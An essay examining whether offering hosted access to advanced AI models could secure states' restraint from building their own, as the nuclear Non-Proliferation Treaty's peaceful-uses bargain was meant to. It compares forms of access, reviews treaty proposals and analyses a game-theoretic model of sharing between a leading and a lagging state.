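# Can hosted access to AI models buy restraint, as peaceful nuclear technology was meant to?

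## The nuclear bargain and the AI proposal modelled on it

In a peaceful-uses bargain, a state accepts limits on a dangerous capability in return for the civilian benefits of the same technology. The best-known example is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and all members promise to help spread nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Several writers on artificial intelligence have proposed a similar bargain, in which states would get hosted access to advanced AI models and in return would not acquire what they need to build such models themselves. Hosted access means using models that run on computers the supplier controls.

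### Reactor fuel and bomb material

Reactors and atomic bombs both release energy by splitting heavy atoms, and they mostly use the same two materials, uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 is a light form of uranium that splits easily. It makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, and nearly all the rest is the heavier uranium-238. Plutonium forms inside reactors.

The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *The nuclear fuel cycle* sets out the steps in making reactor fuel. Miners extract uranium ore, a mill refines it into a concentrate, and a conversion plant turns the concentrate into a gas. An enrichment plant then raises the share of uranium-235 to between 3% and 5%. A fabrication plant makes the enriched uranium into ceramic pellets and seals them in metal tubes. Reactor operators replace about a third of the fuel every 12 to 24 months.

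All enrichment plants working today use centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride gas at 50,000 to 70,000 revolutions a minute. The heavier molecules drift outwards, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. After many rounds the gas reaches reactor grade, and further rounds would take it to the 90% or more uranium-235 that weapons need. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, a tonne of natural uranium can yield 120 to 130 kg of power-reactor fuel or 5.6 kg of weapons-grade material.

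Enriching uranium from 5%, a level used in reactor fuel, to the 90% used in bombs takes less work than reaching 5% in the first place. Producing a kilogram at 5% takes about 7.9 separative work units, the industry's measure of enrichment effort, if the plant's waste is 0.25% uranium-235. On the same assumption, a kilogram at 90% takes roughly 208 units, and about 150 of those go into reaching 5%. By then the plant has discarded nine-tenths of the original material, so there is little left to enrich. A state that can make its own reactor fuel can therefore already do nearly three-quarters of the work of making bomb material.

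Plutonium forms in a running reactor when some uranium-238 atoms absorb neutrons. Spent fuel is about 1% plutonium, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2012 report *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*. Reprocessing separates that plutonium and the leftover uranium from the waste. Plant operators can blend the plutonium with depleted uranium to make fresh fuel, as the World Nuclear Association's *Mixed Oxide (MOX) Fuel* explains, but a weapons programme can use it too.

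Both processes are part of an ordinary civilian fuel cycle, and neither proves an intent to build weapons, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted in its *Fact Sheet* (2021). They attract attention because they can also produce material for a bomb, and obtaining that material is the hardest part of building one. Most states with reactors buy enrichment abroad. In 2022 four companies (Russia's Rosatom, China's CNNC, France's Orano and the British-Dutch-German group Urenco) held nearly all the world's capacity, and the Congressional Research Service judged that a plant serving only a few reactors would probably not be economical. A state can therefore have nuclear electricity without the means to make bomb material, as long as it can keep buying fuel.

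### From Atoms for Peace to the treaty

In the *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953), US President Dwight Eisenhower warned the UN General Assembly that the knowledge behind atomic weapons would eventually reach other nations, "possibly all others". He proposed that the nuclear powers give part of their uranium and fissionable material to a new international agency. The agency would guard this "bank" and allocate the material to agriculture, medicine and, above all, electricity for regions short of power. The states with stockpiles would make the sacrifice, while Eisenhower made no explicit demands of the states that would receive the material.

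The *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (United Nations, 1957), which took effect on 29 July 1957, made the condition on recipients explicit. The agency (IAEA) was to promote atomic energy and, so far as it was able, ensure that its assistance served no military purpose. Its safeguards, a system of accounting and inspections, applied to whatever the agency supplied or arranged, and to other activities only if the states concerned asked. A state could therefore accept a safeguarded reactor and run another without inspection.

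At first the IAEA had little to offer in exchange for restraint. David Fischer, a former IAEA official, wrote in *Looking back* (1987) that Eisenhower had four tasks in mind for the agency, and that by 1957 none was likely to be achieved soon. The superpowers were not going to disarm by drawing down their stocks. Nuclear material, which Eisenhower had assumed was scarce, was in oversupply, and competitive nuclear power was still far off. The agency had no safeguards system yet, while the United States was supplying other countries directly under its own checks. Nor was there much need for a clearing-house for nuclear secrets, because scientists had disclosed almost all of them at a UN conference in Geneva in 1955. Because states could get nuclear help elsewhere in the 1950s, the agency's offer of it could win little restraint.

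Civilian nuclear technology, meanwhile, spread faster than the controls on it. Carl Robichaud, who runs a grant programme on nuclear risk, wrote in the magazine Asterisk that trade under the Atoms for Peace programme made the ability to produce bomb fuel spread faster. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. American and Soviet views on safeguards began to converge that year, and serious negotiations over a treaty started in Geneva in 1965.

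The resulting treaty, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines nuclear-weapon states as those that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Under Article I, these states may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, or help other states get them. Under Article II, every other member promises not to receive, build or otherwise acquire such weapons, or seek help building them. Article III requires each non-nuclear member to accept inspection under a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agreement must cover all nuclear material in all the member's peaceful activities, far more than the Statute's safeguards cover. Article III also bars every member from exporting nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for making it, to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards apply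 to the material.

Article IV sets out the benefits to members. All have an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so long as they comply with Articles I and II. The article does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, and whether the right extends to them has long been disputed. Members also undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those able to help are to do so with regard for the needs of developing regions. Under Article VI, every member undertakes to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and disarmament. This promise has no deadline, and it bears on whether the whole arrangement is fair.

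On paper, this bargain is loose. Article IV specifies no quantities or prices and does not guarantee delivery, and it treats peaceful technology as a right that members already have, not as something they get in return for restraint. It is also not obvious that access to this technology did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Only nine states have them today. In Asterisk, Robichaud credits this to security guarantees, international controls, the threat of sanctions or force, and a norm against acquiring the bomb, but does not list civilian technology among the causes.

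### Using a model without possessing it

An advanced AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. To train it, developers start with arbitrary weights, have the model predict the next fragment of a text, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over an enormous body of text, then train the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks that a program or a person can grade. Training takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, which come from a narrow supply chain. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), NVIDIA dominates the design of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the manufacture of the most advanced ones, using machines from a single firm, ASML.

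To run a trained model, an operator loads its weights onto chips and enters a request, and the chips compute an answer piece by piece. Answering a request takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without asking the developer. They can also copy the file at almost no cost and train the model further, for instance to stop it refusing dangerous requests. Publishing an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, lets everyone do these things permanently, because nobody can recall the copies.

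With hosted access, the supplier keeps the model's weights and runs the model on its own computers. The user types into an app, or the user's software sends a request through an API, an interface between programs, and only the answer is sent back. Cloud companies offer the same arrangement from their own data centres, sometimes inside the customer's country, but the customer never holds the weights. The supplier can log requests, refuse some of them, replace the model or close the account.

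Hosted access is closer to buying electricity across a border than to buying nuclear fuel. A country that has bought fuel can keep a loaded reactor running for many months after deliveries stop. A country with hosted access loses the service when the supplier ends it, and keeps only the answers it has already received. Like spent fuel, which contains plutonium, those answers can still pose a risk. A large enough stock of them can be used to train another model that acquires some of the original's abilities, a practice known as distillation.

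### The proposal in seven premises

Parts of the trade appear in several places. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. The partnership could provide API access centrally to users in participating states, which would keep the model's weights out of recipients' hands. Or it could transfer the model, weights included, to licensed bodies in those states, which could adapt it and offer access at home.

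Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, modelled a technology race mathematically and found that competitors can sometimes reduce the danger through a self-enforcing pact. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries. Other work mostly treats sharing AI's benefits as a way to promote economic growth or national self-determination, but *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* also lists a geopolitical motive. States with leading AI companies might share benefits to win cooperation on governance.

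The claim that hosted access can buy restraint comes apart into seven premises:

1. Hosted access delivers most of the peaceful benefit. A hospital, a ministry or a software firm can do nearly everything it wants through an API.
2. The benefit depends on restraint and beats the fallback. A state that would get access anyway has no reason to promise anything for it, and a state with a good open-weight model, another supplier or a strong programme of its own has little reason.
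3. The supplier can credibly promise continuity. Recipients have to believe that access will survive elections, quarrels and changes of company policy.
4. The recipient can accept the dependence. Even a reliable supplier would hold a switch over part of another country's economy.
5. Someone can monitor use, and access does not hand over the restrained capability. A customer must not be able to do through the API, or to copy by distillation, what it has promised not to build.
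6. Such exchanges change behaviour. States that take the deal have to end up more restrained than they would have been without it, which is a stronger claim than that they end up restrained.
7. The terms are fair, enough so that recipients have good reason to sign and to go on complying.

The following sections test the premises in this order. Some would damage the bargain more than others if they proved false. If states dislike the dependence, fewer of them will sign, or they will demand more in return. If access itself passes on the dangerous capability, the bargain will defeat its purpose by spreading that capability.

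### The dispute over the analogy

Some specialists reject the nuclear comparison outright, as in Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023), but it remains popular. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to the nuclear domain for lessons about AI. The usual justification is that both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, matter strategically and could do harm on a global scale. Robichaud argues more specifically in Asterisk that the bomb is a rare precedent for holding back a powerful technology, because jet engines, radar and computers from the same decade spread everywhere and the bomb did not.

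Hatz also argues that the analogy can be useful even where AI and nuclear technology are not much alike. It supplies warnings and concepts for strategic rivalry, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. If a nuclear arrangement would fail for AI, it helps to know which difference would cause the failure.

AI differs greatly from nuclear technology, and the difference critics raise most readily is its generality. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, as AI Frontiers points out, and the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is in weapons. AI has uses in nearly every sector and is not in itself a weapon. Access to it is therefore a bigger prize than a reactor and might secure more restraint, but AI is harder to divide into a peaceful part to share and a dangerous part to withhold. An inspector can measure whether uranium is enriched to 5% or 90%,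 whereas a model uses much the same skill to repair a hospital's software as to find weaknesses in a rival's network.

A related objection is that AI lacks a clear threshold. Even one old, crude bomb transforms a state's position, so it is obvious what would break a promise not to acquire any. AI gives an advantage by degrees, so the parties to an AI bargain would have to choose a line, such as a maximum size of training run, and would probably have to keep moving it.

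I think the word "copying" wrongly suggests a single problem, because both model weights and the ability to make new ones can spread.

A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which exporters can refuse to sell. AI Frontiers argues that AI has no ingredient suppliers can withhold so firmly, because software and know-how can be copied indefinitely, smugglers have reportedly moved advanced chips to China on a large scale, and better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware. Hosted access answers part of this objection, since customers can't copy weights they never receive. But states can still use open-weight models from other developers, and if those are good enough for most business and military purposes, a state has little reason to give anything up for access to a better one.

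Critics also point out that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to persuade governments of the danger. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, written by historians for RWTH Aachen, agrees, but argues that it is too simple to say the shock of 1945 convinced leaders to stop proliferation. The dates support this argument, since Eisenhower's plan in 1953 was to distribute nuclear material, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not follow until 1968.

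Governments largely ran the nuclear field when they promised cooperation in Article IV, whereas private firms build the leading AI models. A government that offers hosted access must therefore pay or compel a company to keep serving the recipient, and the company needs its government's permission to serve customers abroad. Because either can end the access, the recipient would need assurances from both.

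## What would be offered and what would be given up

A supplier can provide AI in several forms that give the recipient different amounts of control. A public API, a reserved cloud service and a model that the supplier runs inside the recipient's country are all hosted access, because the supplier holds the weights and operates the computers. A recipient of sealed weights, chips or open weights operates the computers itself.

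### From a public API to open weights

| Form | What the recipient can do | What it cannot do | Who can stop it | Nearest nuclear form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | Send requests and build software on the answers | Copy or freely alter the weights; keep a version the supplier retires | Developer, cloud company, or their governments | Imported electricity |
| Reserved cloud service | The same, with computing capacity set aside for it | The same | The same parties, within the limits of a contract | Electricity on a long-term contract |
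| Model in the recipient's country, run by the supplier | Keep its data at home | Run or alter the model without the supplier | Supplier, its government, or the host government | Leased fuel that the supplier takes back |
| Sealed weights | Run the model itself, in private | Read the weights or retrain the model | Whoever renews the licence; nobody, if it never expires | Purchased fuel |
| Chips | Run or train any model it can get or build | Make replacement chips | Nobody after delivery, unless the chips have remote controls | A reactor or, in large numbers, an enrichment plant |
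| Open weights | Run, copy, retrain and pass on the model | Retrain it on a large scale without many chips | Nobody | None |

A developer can close its API to a whole country. In January 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic excluded Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria from their apps and APIs, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. The cloud company that runs the computers can also stop the service, and so can the government of the country where the computers are located. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that a handful of countries, mostly in the Global North, host the vast majority of the big cloud companies' AI data centres. Together, a few governments could therefore cut off most of the world's hosted access.

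Imported electricity is the closest comparison to an API, but electricity suppliers are easier to switch because a kilowatt-hour is the same whoever generates it. Models differ, so a hospital that has built software around one has to test that software again before switching to another. Engineers can also use a model to write the software for training another one, while buying electricity does little to help a country build a power station.

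In a reserved cloud service, the supplier sets chips aside for one customer, so demand from others does not slow the service. The contract may also fix which version of the model the customer gets. Like a long-term electricity contract, such an arrangement protects the customer from shortages and gives it grounds for complaint if the supplier ends the service, but it does not prevent the supplier from doing so.

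A supplier can also install a model in a data centre inside the recipient's country and run it there, so that medical or tax records never cross the border. The closest nuclear arrangement is a fuel lease, in which the supplier keeps ownership of the fuel, the recipient burns it in its own reactor, and the supplier takes back the spent fuel with the plutonium still in it. The supplier could stop the model immediately by disabling it, which it could not do with leased fuel, but it could not take back the answers the model had already given. The host government could also seize the machines and try to extract the weights, a risk the supplier would not face at home.

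Sealed weights are a model that the recipient can run but cannot read. The supplier encrypts the file, and a protected area of the chip, called a secure enclave, decrypts it only while computing an answer. Like purchased nuclear fuel, sealed weights give a country some independence from its supplier, but they do not run out as fuel does. To keep its leverage, a supplier would have to design the seal so that the model stopped working unless the supplier renewed a licence. The technology is also immature. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives an estimate, based on earlier work, that controls built into chips would need another two to five years of development before they could resist secret tampering by a capable state.

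Chips give the recipient far more freedom. A reactor cannot enrich uranium, but the chips that run a model for a hospital can also train one, if there are enough of them with fast connections. A few chips are like a reactor, while many thousands are like an enrichment plant. Suppliers might partly separate the two uses by limiting the speed of the connections. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster links between chips than running a model does, according to Scher and colleagues, so a cluster with slow links could in effect only run models. Suppliers also keep some leverage after delivery. Haydn Belfield argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that advanced chips are hard to stockpile, because new generations make old ones uncompetitive within a few years or even months.

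A recipient can also rent chips in a supplier's data centre and train its own model there. This gives it much of an owner's freedom, but the supplier can watch the pattern of computing and end the rental.

A supplier can't use open-weight models as a conditional benefit, because once it has published the weights it can no longer withhold them. Open weights have no close nuclear counterpart, and the nearest would be enriched uranium that anyone could copy for free. *Toward a Dual-Risk Framework for AI Governance* (Argüello, 2025) points out that open-weight models have no kill switch that works at scale, no enforceable updates and no central record of use. They are also rapidly catching up with closed models, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026).

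### What the recipient would promise

A recipient might accept one or more of these restraints:

- It trains no model above a stated size. The usual measure is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, known as FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ by Belfield's figure. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model.
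- It allows no unlicensed chip clusters. Scher and colleagues would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to stand in a declared and monitored site.
- It does not re-export chips. Belfield would have manufacturers give each advanced chip an identity number and report every transfer to a registry, so that a recipient could not quietly pass chips on.
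- It releases no dangerous weights. The state would stop its companies from publishing or selling them, and make the companies protect them against theft.
- It makes no military use of what it receives.

A state that breaks a promise not to use a hosted model for military purposes leaves traces in the supplier's logs, and the supplier can close its account. The limit on training covers models the state builds for itself, which those logs don't record. The state could keep its promise about the hosted model and still train a military model on its own chips. To check that it isn't doing so, someone has to know where its chips are and what they are being used for.

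Like the IAEA's safeguards before the NPT, AI companies' terms of service are tied to what the supplier provides. Customers around the world accept these terms, and their governments give up nothing. A state that promised only to behave well on the hosted model would be signing an ordinary licence. To offer the kind of restraint that nuclear agreements sought, it would have to make commitments about its own computers.

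Some promises would also protect the supplier's sales more than anyone's safety. *Options and Motivations* cites a ban on developing competing models and a duty to use only the supplier's cloud services. A ban on competing models could serve either purpose, so the parties would need to define forbidden models by what makes them dangerous, not by whether they compete with the supplier's.

### The main proposals and their terms

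The proposals that offer hosted access mostly ask for regulation and cooperation in return. The proposal with the strictest limits on building offers supervised chips instead.

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed a club of states led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would apply common safety rules to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), share its benefits, and keep non-members from obtaining dangerous systems. The states that stood to gain most from AI would have to contribute to programmes for the rest. Recipients could choose among subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity for running them, support for building their own abilities, and cash. A member that broke the rules could lose access to both frontier chips and models.

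Members of this club would promise to regulate frontier AI development, a much weaker commitment than abstaining from it. O'Keefe also warns that a badly designed scheme could let a state defect and keep the computing power or weights it had received. This is a strong argument for hosted access, since a state that defected would keep only the answers it had already received. Cash lacks this advantage, because a state could spend it on chips.

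Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, states could import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only if they complied with the safeguards of a new international agency. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips is this advanced, so most of the electronics trade would go on as before. The plan begins with the registry, which would at first need reports from only six companies. Audits of who holds the chips would follow, then security features on the chips. Exporters would refuse to supply states outside the agency only in the last stage.

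Belfield presents the Secure Chips Agreement as an NPT for AI, but non-nuclear members of the NPT gave up nuclear weapons altogether, whereas a state that complied with the agreement could still use its chips to train frontier models. The agreement would get states that build AI to do so safely, but it would not give them a reason to stop.

Another suggestion is that the United States give its allies monitored access to unreleased models, and that the allies adopt domestic controls to keep weaponised AI from spreading. The United States could limit what it gave away by offering a model one to three generations old, a model for a narrow purpose, or a slower service. Rival states might get narrow defensive models if they credibly stopped some of their most dangerous development. This offer comes closest to trading the use of models for a promise not to build them, but it gives little to the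 states with the most to give up. Before agreeing to stop, a government with its own advanced programme might want a say in how the United States develops and deploys AI.

*Options and Motivations* lists what could be shared: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, or the money they earn. Any of these could be conditional on joining international safety efforts. Access would give the most leverage where people can't afford it at market prices. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Suppliers could offer subsidies or lower regional prices, although customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the discount.

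In other proposals the exchange is looser. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford working paper, combines the redistribution of AI's economic gains with technology transfer, training and the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Technology transfer and non-proliferation conflict here, because the engineers who learn to adapt a model are also the people a country would need to build one. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025), Wiaterek and Snoeij argue that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. Under the draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), states would limit the computing power behind advanced AI but promise only to work together in good faith on distributing benefits, a commitment at least as loose as Article IV of the NPT.

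The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that the US government support useful AI applications abroad to reduce other countries' demand for frontier computing of their own, alongside partnerships on secure data centres in the Gulf. It would ask for no promise in return for the applications. If the support worked, recipients would lose interest in building their own, and nobody would have to enforce anything. But a recipient could also change its mind without breaking any agreement.

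Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The United States and China would lead the halt and accept the same caps as other states. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of older models would have to stay below 10²³. States would have 120 days to move large clusters into declared sites. They would also have to restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose models. Such research has been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year, so without restrictions, models would keep getting stronger under a fixed cap.

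In return, members could own AI chips, buy new ones and keep running existing models under supervision. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely. The new authority could also exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars from the cap. Hosted access would mainly be something members could take away from outsiders. Members would refuse to sell them chips and, if that were not enough, could also bar them from renting chips or using models through an API.

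### A ministry, a cyber-defence agency and a university

Whether hosted access delivers most of the peaceful benefit depends on the user. The three cases here are based on what each form of access technically allows, not on field trials.

A health ministry would benefit from hosted access. It could use an API to translate leaflets, summarise records, draft guidance and look for outbreaks in public-health data. If the law required patient records to stay in the country, the supplier could host the model there. The ministry would not need the weights for any of this. It might want a specialised model for reading X-rays, which it would have to train or commission, but even Scher and colleagues would leave research on medical diagnosis unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

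Internet access is a bigger obstacle. Only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, according to *Options and Motivations*, and one study there found that 12% of rural residents had internet access, compared with 47% in towns. A rural clinic with an unreliable connection might get more from a small open-weight model on a laptop than from a much better hosted model it often can't reach.

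Hosted access would give a cyber-defence agency the capabilities it wants, but perhaps not on terms it could accept. Its analysts could use a strong hosted model to search government software for weaknesses, analyse malicious code and write fixes. Suppliers also have a reason to help, since stopping an attack in one country can keep it from spreading to others. But the agency would have to send a foreign company the source code of its systems and, in effect, a running list of their flaws. The supplier's filters might also misclassify the agency's work as an attack and block it.

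The agency would also need the model most during an attack, when the connection might be down, or during a dispute with the supplier's government. Hosting the model inside the country would help if the connection failed, and sealed weights could keep the agency's requests private. An agency with only API access would be wise to keep an open-weight model in reserve, even a weaker one.

A university that wants to train models would gain the least from hosted access. Its researchers can use an API to study how a model behaves and build applications on it. They can't examine the weights or train a model from scratch with their own data and methods, and suppliers limit how far customers may modify a model's behaviour. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points out that companies may also restrict API access to prevent imitation, which could rule out socially valuable uses. As a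 remedy, it proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international body that could give underserved groups legitimate access to advanced AI.

How much the university would lose depends on the restraint its government accepts. Under the limits that Scher and colleagues propose, it could train models of up to 10²² FLOP without approval, which would take about a week on 16 H100 chips. On the same chips, 10²³ FLOP would take about ten weeks and 10²⁴ about two years. A department could do plenty of research within those limits. The restrictions on research would hurt more. States would have to stop their universities from teaching or publishing any work the new authority prohibited, which could include better methods of training general-purpose models.

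Rented chips would suit such a university better than a hosted model. Its researchers could train any model up to the agreed limit, while the cloud company checked the pattern of computing for signs of a training run above it. Without such access, a government that accepted the bargain would give its best AI researchers another reason to emigrate. Many already do. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers who had trained in India stayed there.

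## When access is worth more than the alternatives

Companies already sell hosted access in most of the world, and a government that can subscribe to a model has no reason to give up a training programme in exchange for access. Hosted access can therefore secure restraint only if suppliers deny it to states that refuse the restraint and withdraw it from states that accept and then cheat.

### Making access conditional

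A supplier country can cut off customers in countries that refuse its terms, but its companies then lose revenue, and the governments that refused will see the offer as a threat. It can instead offer something that nobody can buy on the open market, such as an unreleased model, guaranteed computing capacity or a steep discount. That offer is worth only the difference between the special product and the ordinary one. If anyone can buy a model that is six months old, a state that signs only gets each model six months earlier.

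*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) draws on dozens of interviews with officials, academics and companies to describe three competing American strategies. Supporters of control would keep the best technology within a small group of allies. Supporters of diffusion would export it quickly and widely, before Chinese companies take the same markets. Supporters of leverage would use exports to extract concessions. Only leverage leads to a peaceful-uses bargain, because a government pursuing control has little to offer outsiders and one pursuing diffusion won't refuse a sale.

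In June 2026, the US government suspended foreign access to two Claude models, showing that it can deny hosted access. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts a tiered system in which ordinary models are sold almost everywhere and the most advanced ones go to selected partners. The United States could then offer access on conditions. The article proposes that allies in the higher tiers commit to common cybersecurity standards, incident reports, controls on end users and limits on passing the technology on. It does not propose that they stop building models, and it advises Europe to rebuild its own capacity wherever losing access would be intolerable.

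*Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, an interview from June 2026, describes a harsher form of conditional access. If middle powers (influential states that rank below the United States and China) tried to build a frontier model together, the United States would probably try to stop them with tariffs, less intelligence sharing, a block on Nvidia chips or limits on their use of American coding agents. Access would then depend on not building such a model, though no treaty would require this.

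### The exemption for India

Nuclear exporters were slow to make civilian help conditional on NPT membership. Stafford and Trager cite the political scientist Dane Swango, who argued that the United States was willing to share nuclear technology with some states outside the treaty. India, which never joined, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons writes that after the test, most major suppliers began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements, and that the prospect of civilian technology then persuaded some states to join the NPT.

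The main exporters also formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 the group agreed that non-nuclear states could buy reactors and fuel only if they placed all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. India counts as a non-nuclear state under the treaty because it first tested a nuclear device after 1967, so the rule shut it out of most nuclear trade. By 2008 its reactors were running well below capacity for lack of uranium.

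On 6 September 2008, after a long American campaign, the group exempted India from the rule. India had promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and to place 14 of the 22 power reactors it had or was building under safeguards. It also promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and not to export enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that lacked it. It kept its weapons and remained free to make more material for them.

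Supporters of the exemption argued that India had not disarmed after three decades of denial and would not after another three. They said the exemption would at least bring more reactors under inspection, reward a state that had not spread weapons technology, and help India burn less coal. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, backed it.

Opponents replied that India had obtained the main benefit of treaty membership without promising to forgo nuclear weapons, as states such as Japan and South Korea had done for the same right to trade. They added that imported fuel would let India reserve its own scarce uranium for weapons, and that if the suppliers waived their rule to gain a large market and a useful partner against China, other exporters could treat the rule as negotiable. China later built at least four more power reactors in Pakistan, another state outside the treaty, without seeking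 an exemption.

No member left the NPT in response, so the exemption did not destroy the bargain, but it showed large states that they can gain by holding out. AI suppliers would also be tempted to grant exemptions, since the countries with the biggest markets and the most engineers can refuse restraint most easily and are the customers companies would least like to lose.

### How sharing can stop a race

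Even when access is conditional, no court can make a powerful state keep its side of the deal. Stafford and Trager asked when an agreement would hold because both sides prefer keeping it to breaking it. Their model is a game between two states, a leader and a laggard, that accumulate AI knowledge until one of them reaches "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes their strategic position for good. Each round has three steps:

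1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1. Research produces one unit of knowledge with probability ν. With probability φ it causes a failure, such as an accident, that costs both states λ.
2. Both states learn what happened. Neither knows in advance how much knowledge the breakthrough takes, but each discovery that advances the frontier has probability θ of being the decisive one.
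3. The state that is ahead decides how much of its extra knowledge to share, if any.

A unit of knowledge is worth α a round. If both states have it, each gets α/2, and if only the leader has it, the leader gets α. After the breakthrough, the winner gains τ in every round and the other state loses κ. Both states value future rounds somewhat less than the present one.

Without an agreement, the two states may race until one wins, or the laggard may drop out once it falls too far behind. Under the sharing agreement, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one unit of older knowledge, which keeps the gap between them constant. If the leader withholds a unit, or the laggard does any research, they go back to racing and never cooperate again.

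Both sides can gain when the leader shares its technology and the laggard does no research of its own. The leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, while the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. There are also fewer failures, because only the leader experiments and the laggard receives technology the leader has already tested.

If the leader makes one large payment to keep the laggard out of the race, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Regular payments can fail too, because the leader keeps advancing while the laggard does nothing. Eventually the laggard is too far behind to race effectively, and the leader has no more reason to pay. The laggard can foresee this, so it would rather start racing shortly before that point, while it still has a chance. The leader can foresee that as well and would stop paying earlier still. The same reasoning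 applies at each earlier point, so the two never reach a deal. Sharing access avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to race again if the leader cheats.

Stafford and Trager found cases in which both sharing and payment work, and others in which only payment does. Sharing has the advantage over payment when ordinary advances come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far off.

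A larger lead makes a deal easier if ordinary AI knowledge is worth little, because a distant laggard has little hope of winning and gives up little by not racing. If that knowledge is valuable enough that even a hopeless laggard would keep doing research, the deal depends on the leader's willingness to share, and the lead must be neither too large nor too small. A leader far ahead expects to win anyway and would rather keep its discoveries. When the lead is small, the leader would gladly share, but the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning.

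Stafford and Trager illustrate this with a numerical case in which the winner gains 1 a round from the breakthrough and the loser loses 4. With a gap of one unit, the laggard breaks the deal. With a gap of two, both keep it, and with three or more, the leader breaks it. When they reduce the loser's loss from 4 to 1, the deal fails at every gap, which shows that higher stakes can make cooperation easier. With the smaller loss, the laggard would accept any terms, but the leader has too little to fear from a race to give anything away.

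They find the same pattern in the negotiation of the NPT. A US intelligence estimate in 1958 judged several countries capable of building nuclear weapons within ten years, and some of those countries later objected to the first American and Soviet draft of the treaty. From the second half of 1967, the superpowers revised the draft to promise access to peaceful nuclear technology. On this reading, the superpowers made concessions because some states were close to a bomb, and most states were still far enough from one to accept the offer. The history fits the model, but it can't show how much of the restraint resulted from access to technology, because some of these states also received security guarantees.

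Where the gap is small, though, history gives little reason to expect restraint. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. A bargain over AI is therefore more likely to attract states that are well behind than to stop the closest competitor.

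### Use without knowledge

The model assumes two states, each acting as a single decision-maker, that both know how far the laggard is behind the leader. In some extensions, Stafford and Trager let one side hide its research or its discoveries, and found that deals could still hold under some conditions. They did not add other suppliers, so the laggard can't turn to anyone else. The laggard also keeps any knowledge the leader shares.

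Hosted access does not meet that last assumption, because a recipient can use the supplier's newest model every day and learn almost nothing about how to train one. Stafford and Trager mention API access in a footnote as another way to compensate a laggard, but they did not model it. By their own logic, it resembles payment more than sharing. Hosting is safe for the supplier because the recipient cannot keep the model, but it also leaves the recipient's ability to build one unchanged while the supplier's improves. After several years, the recipient's threat to start a programme may no longer worry anyone. The supplier would then have less reason to keep providing access, and could raise the price or end access.

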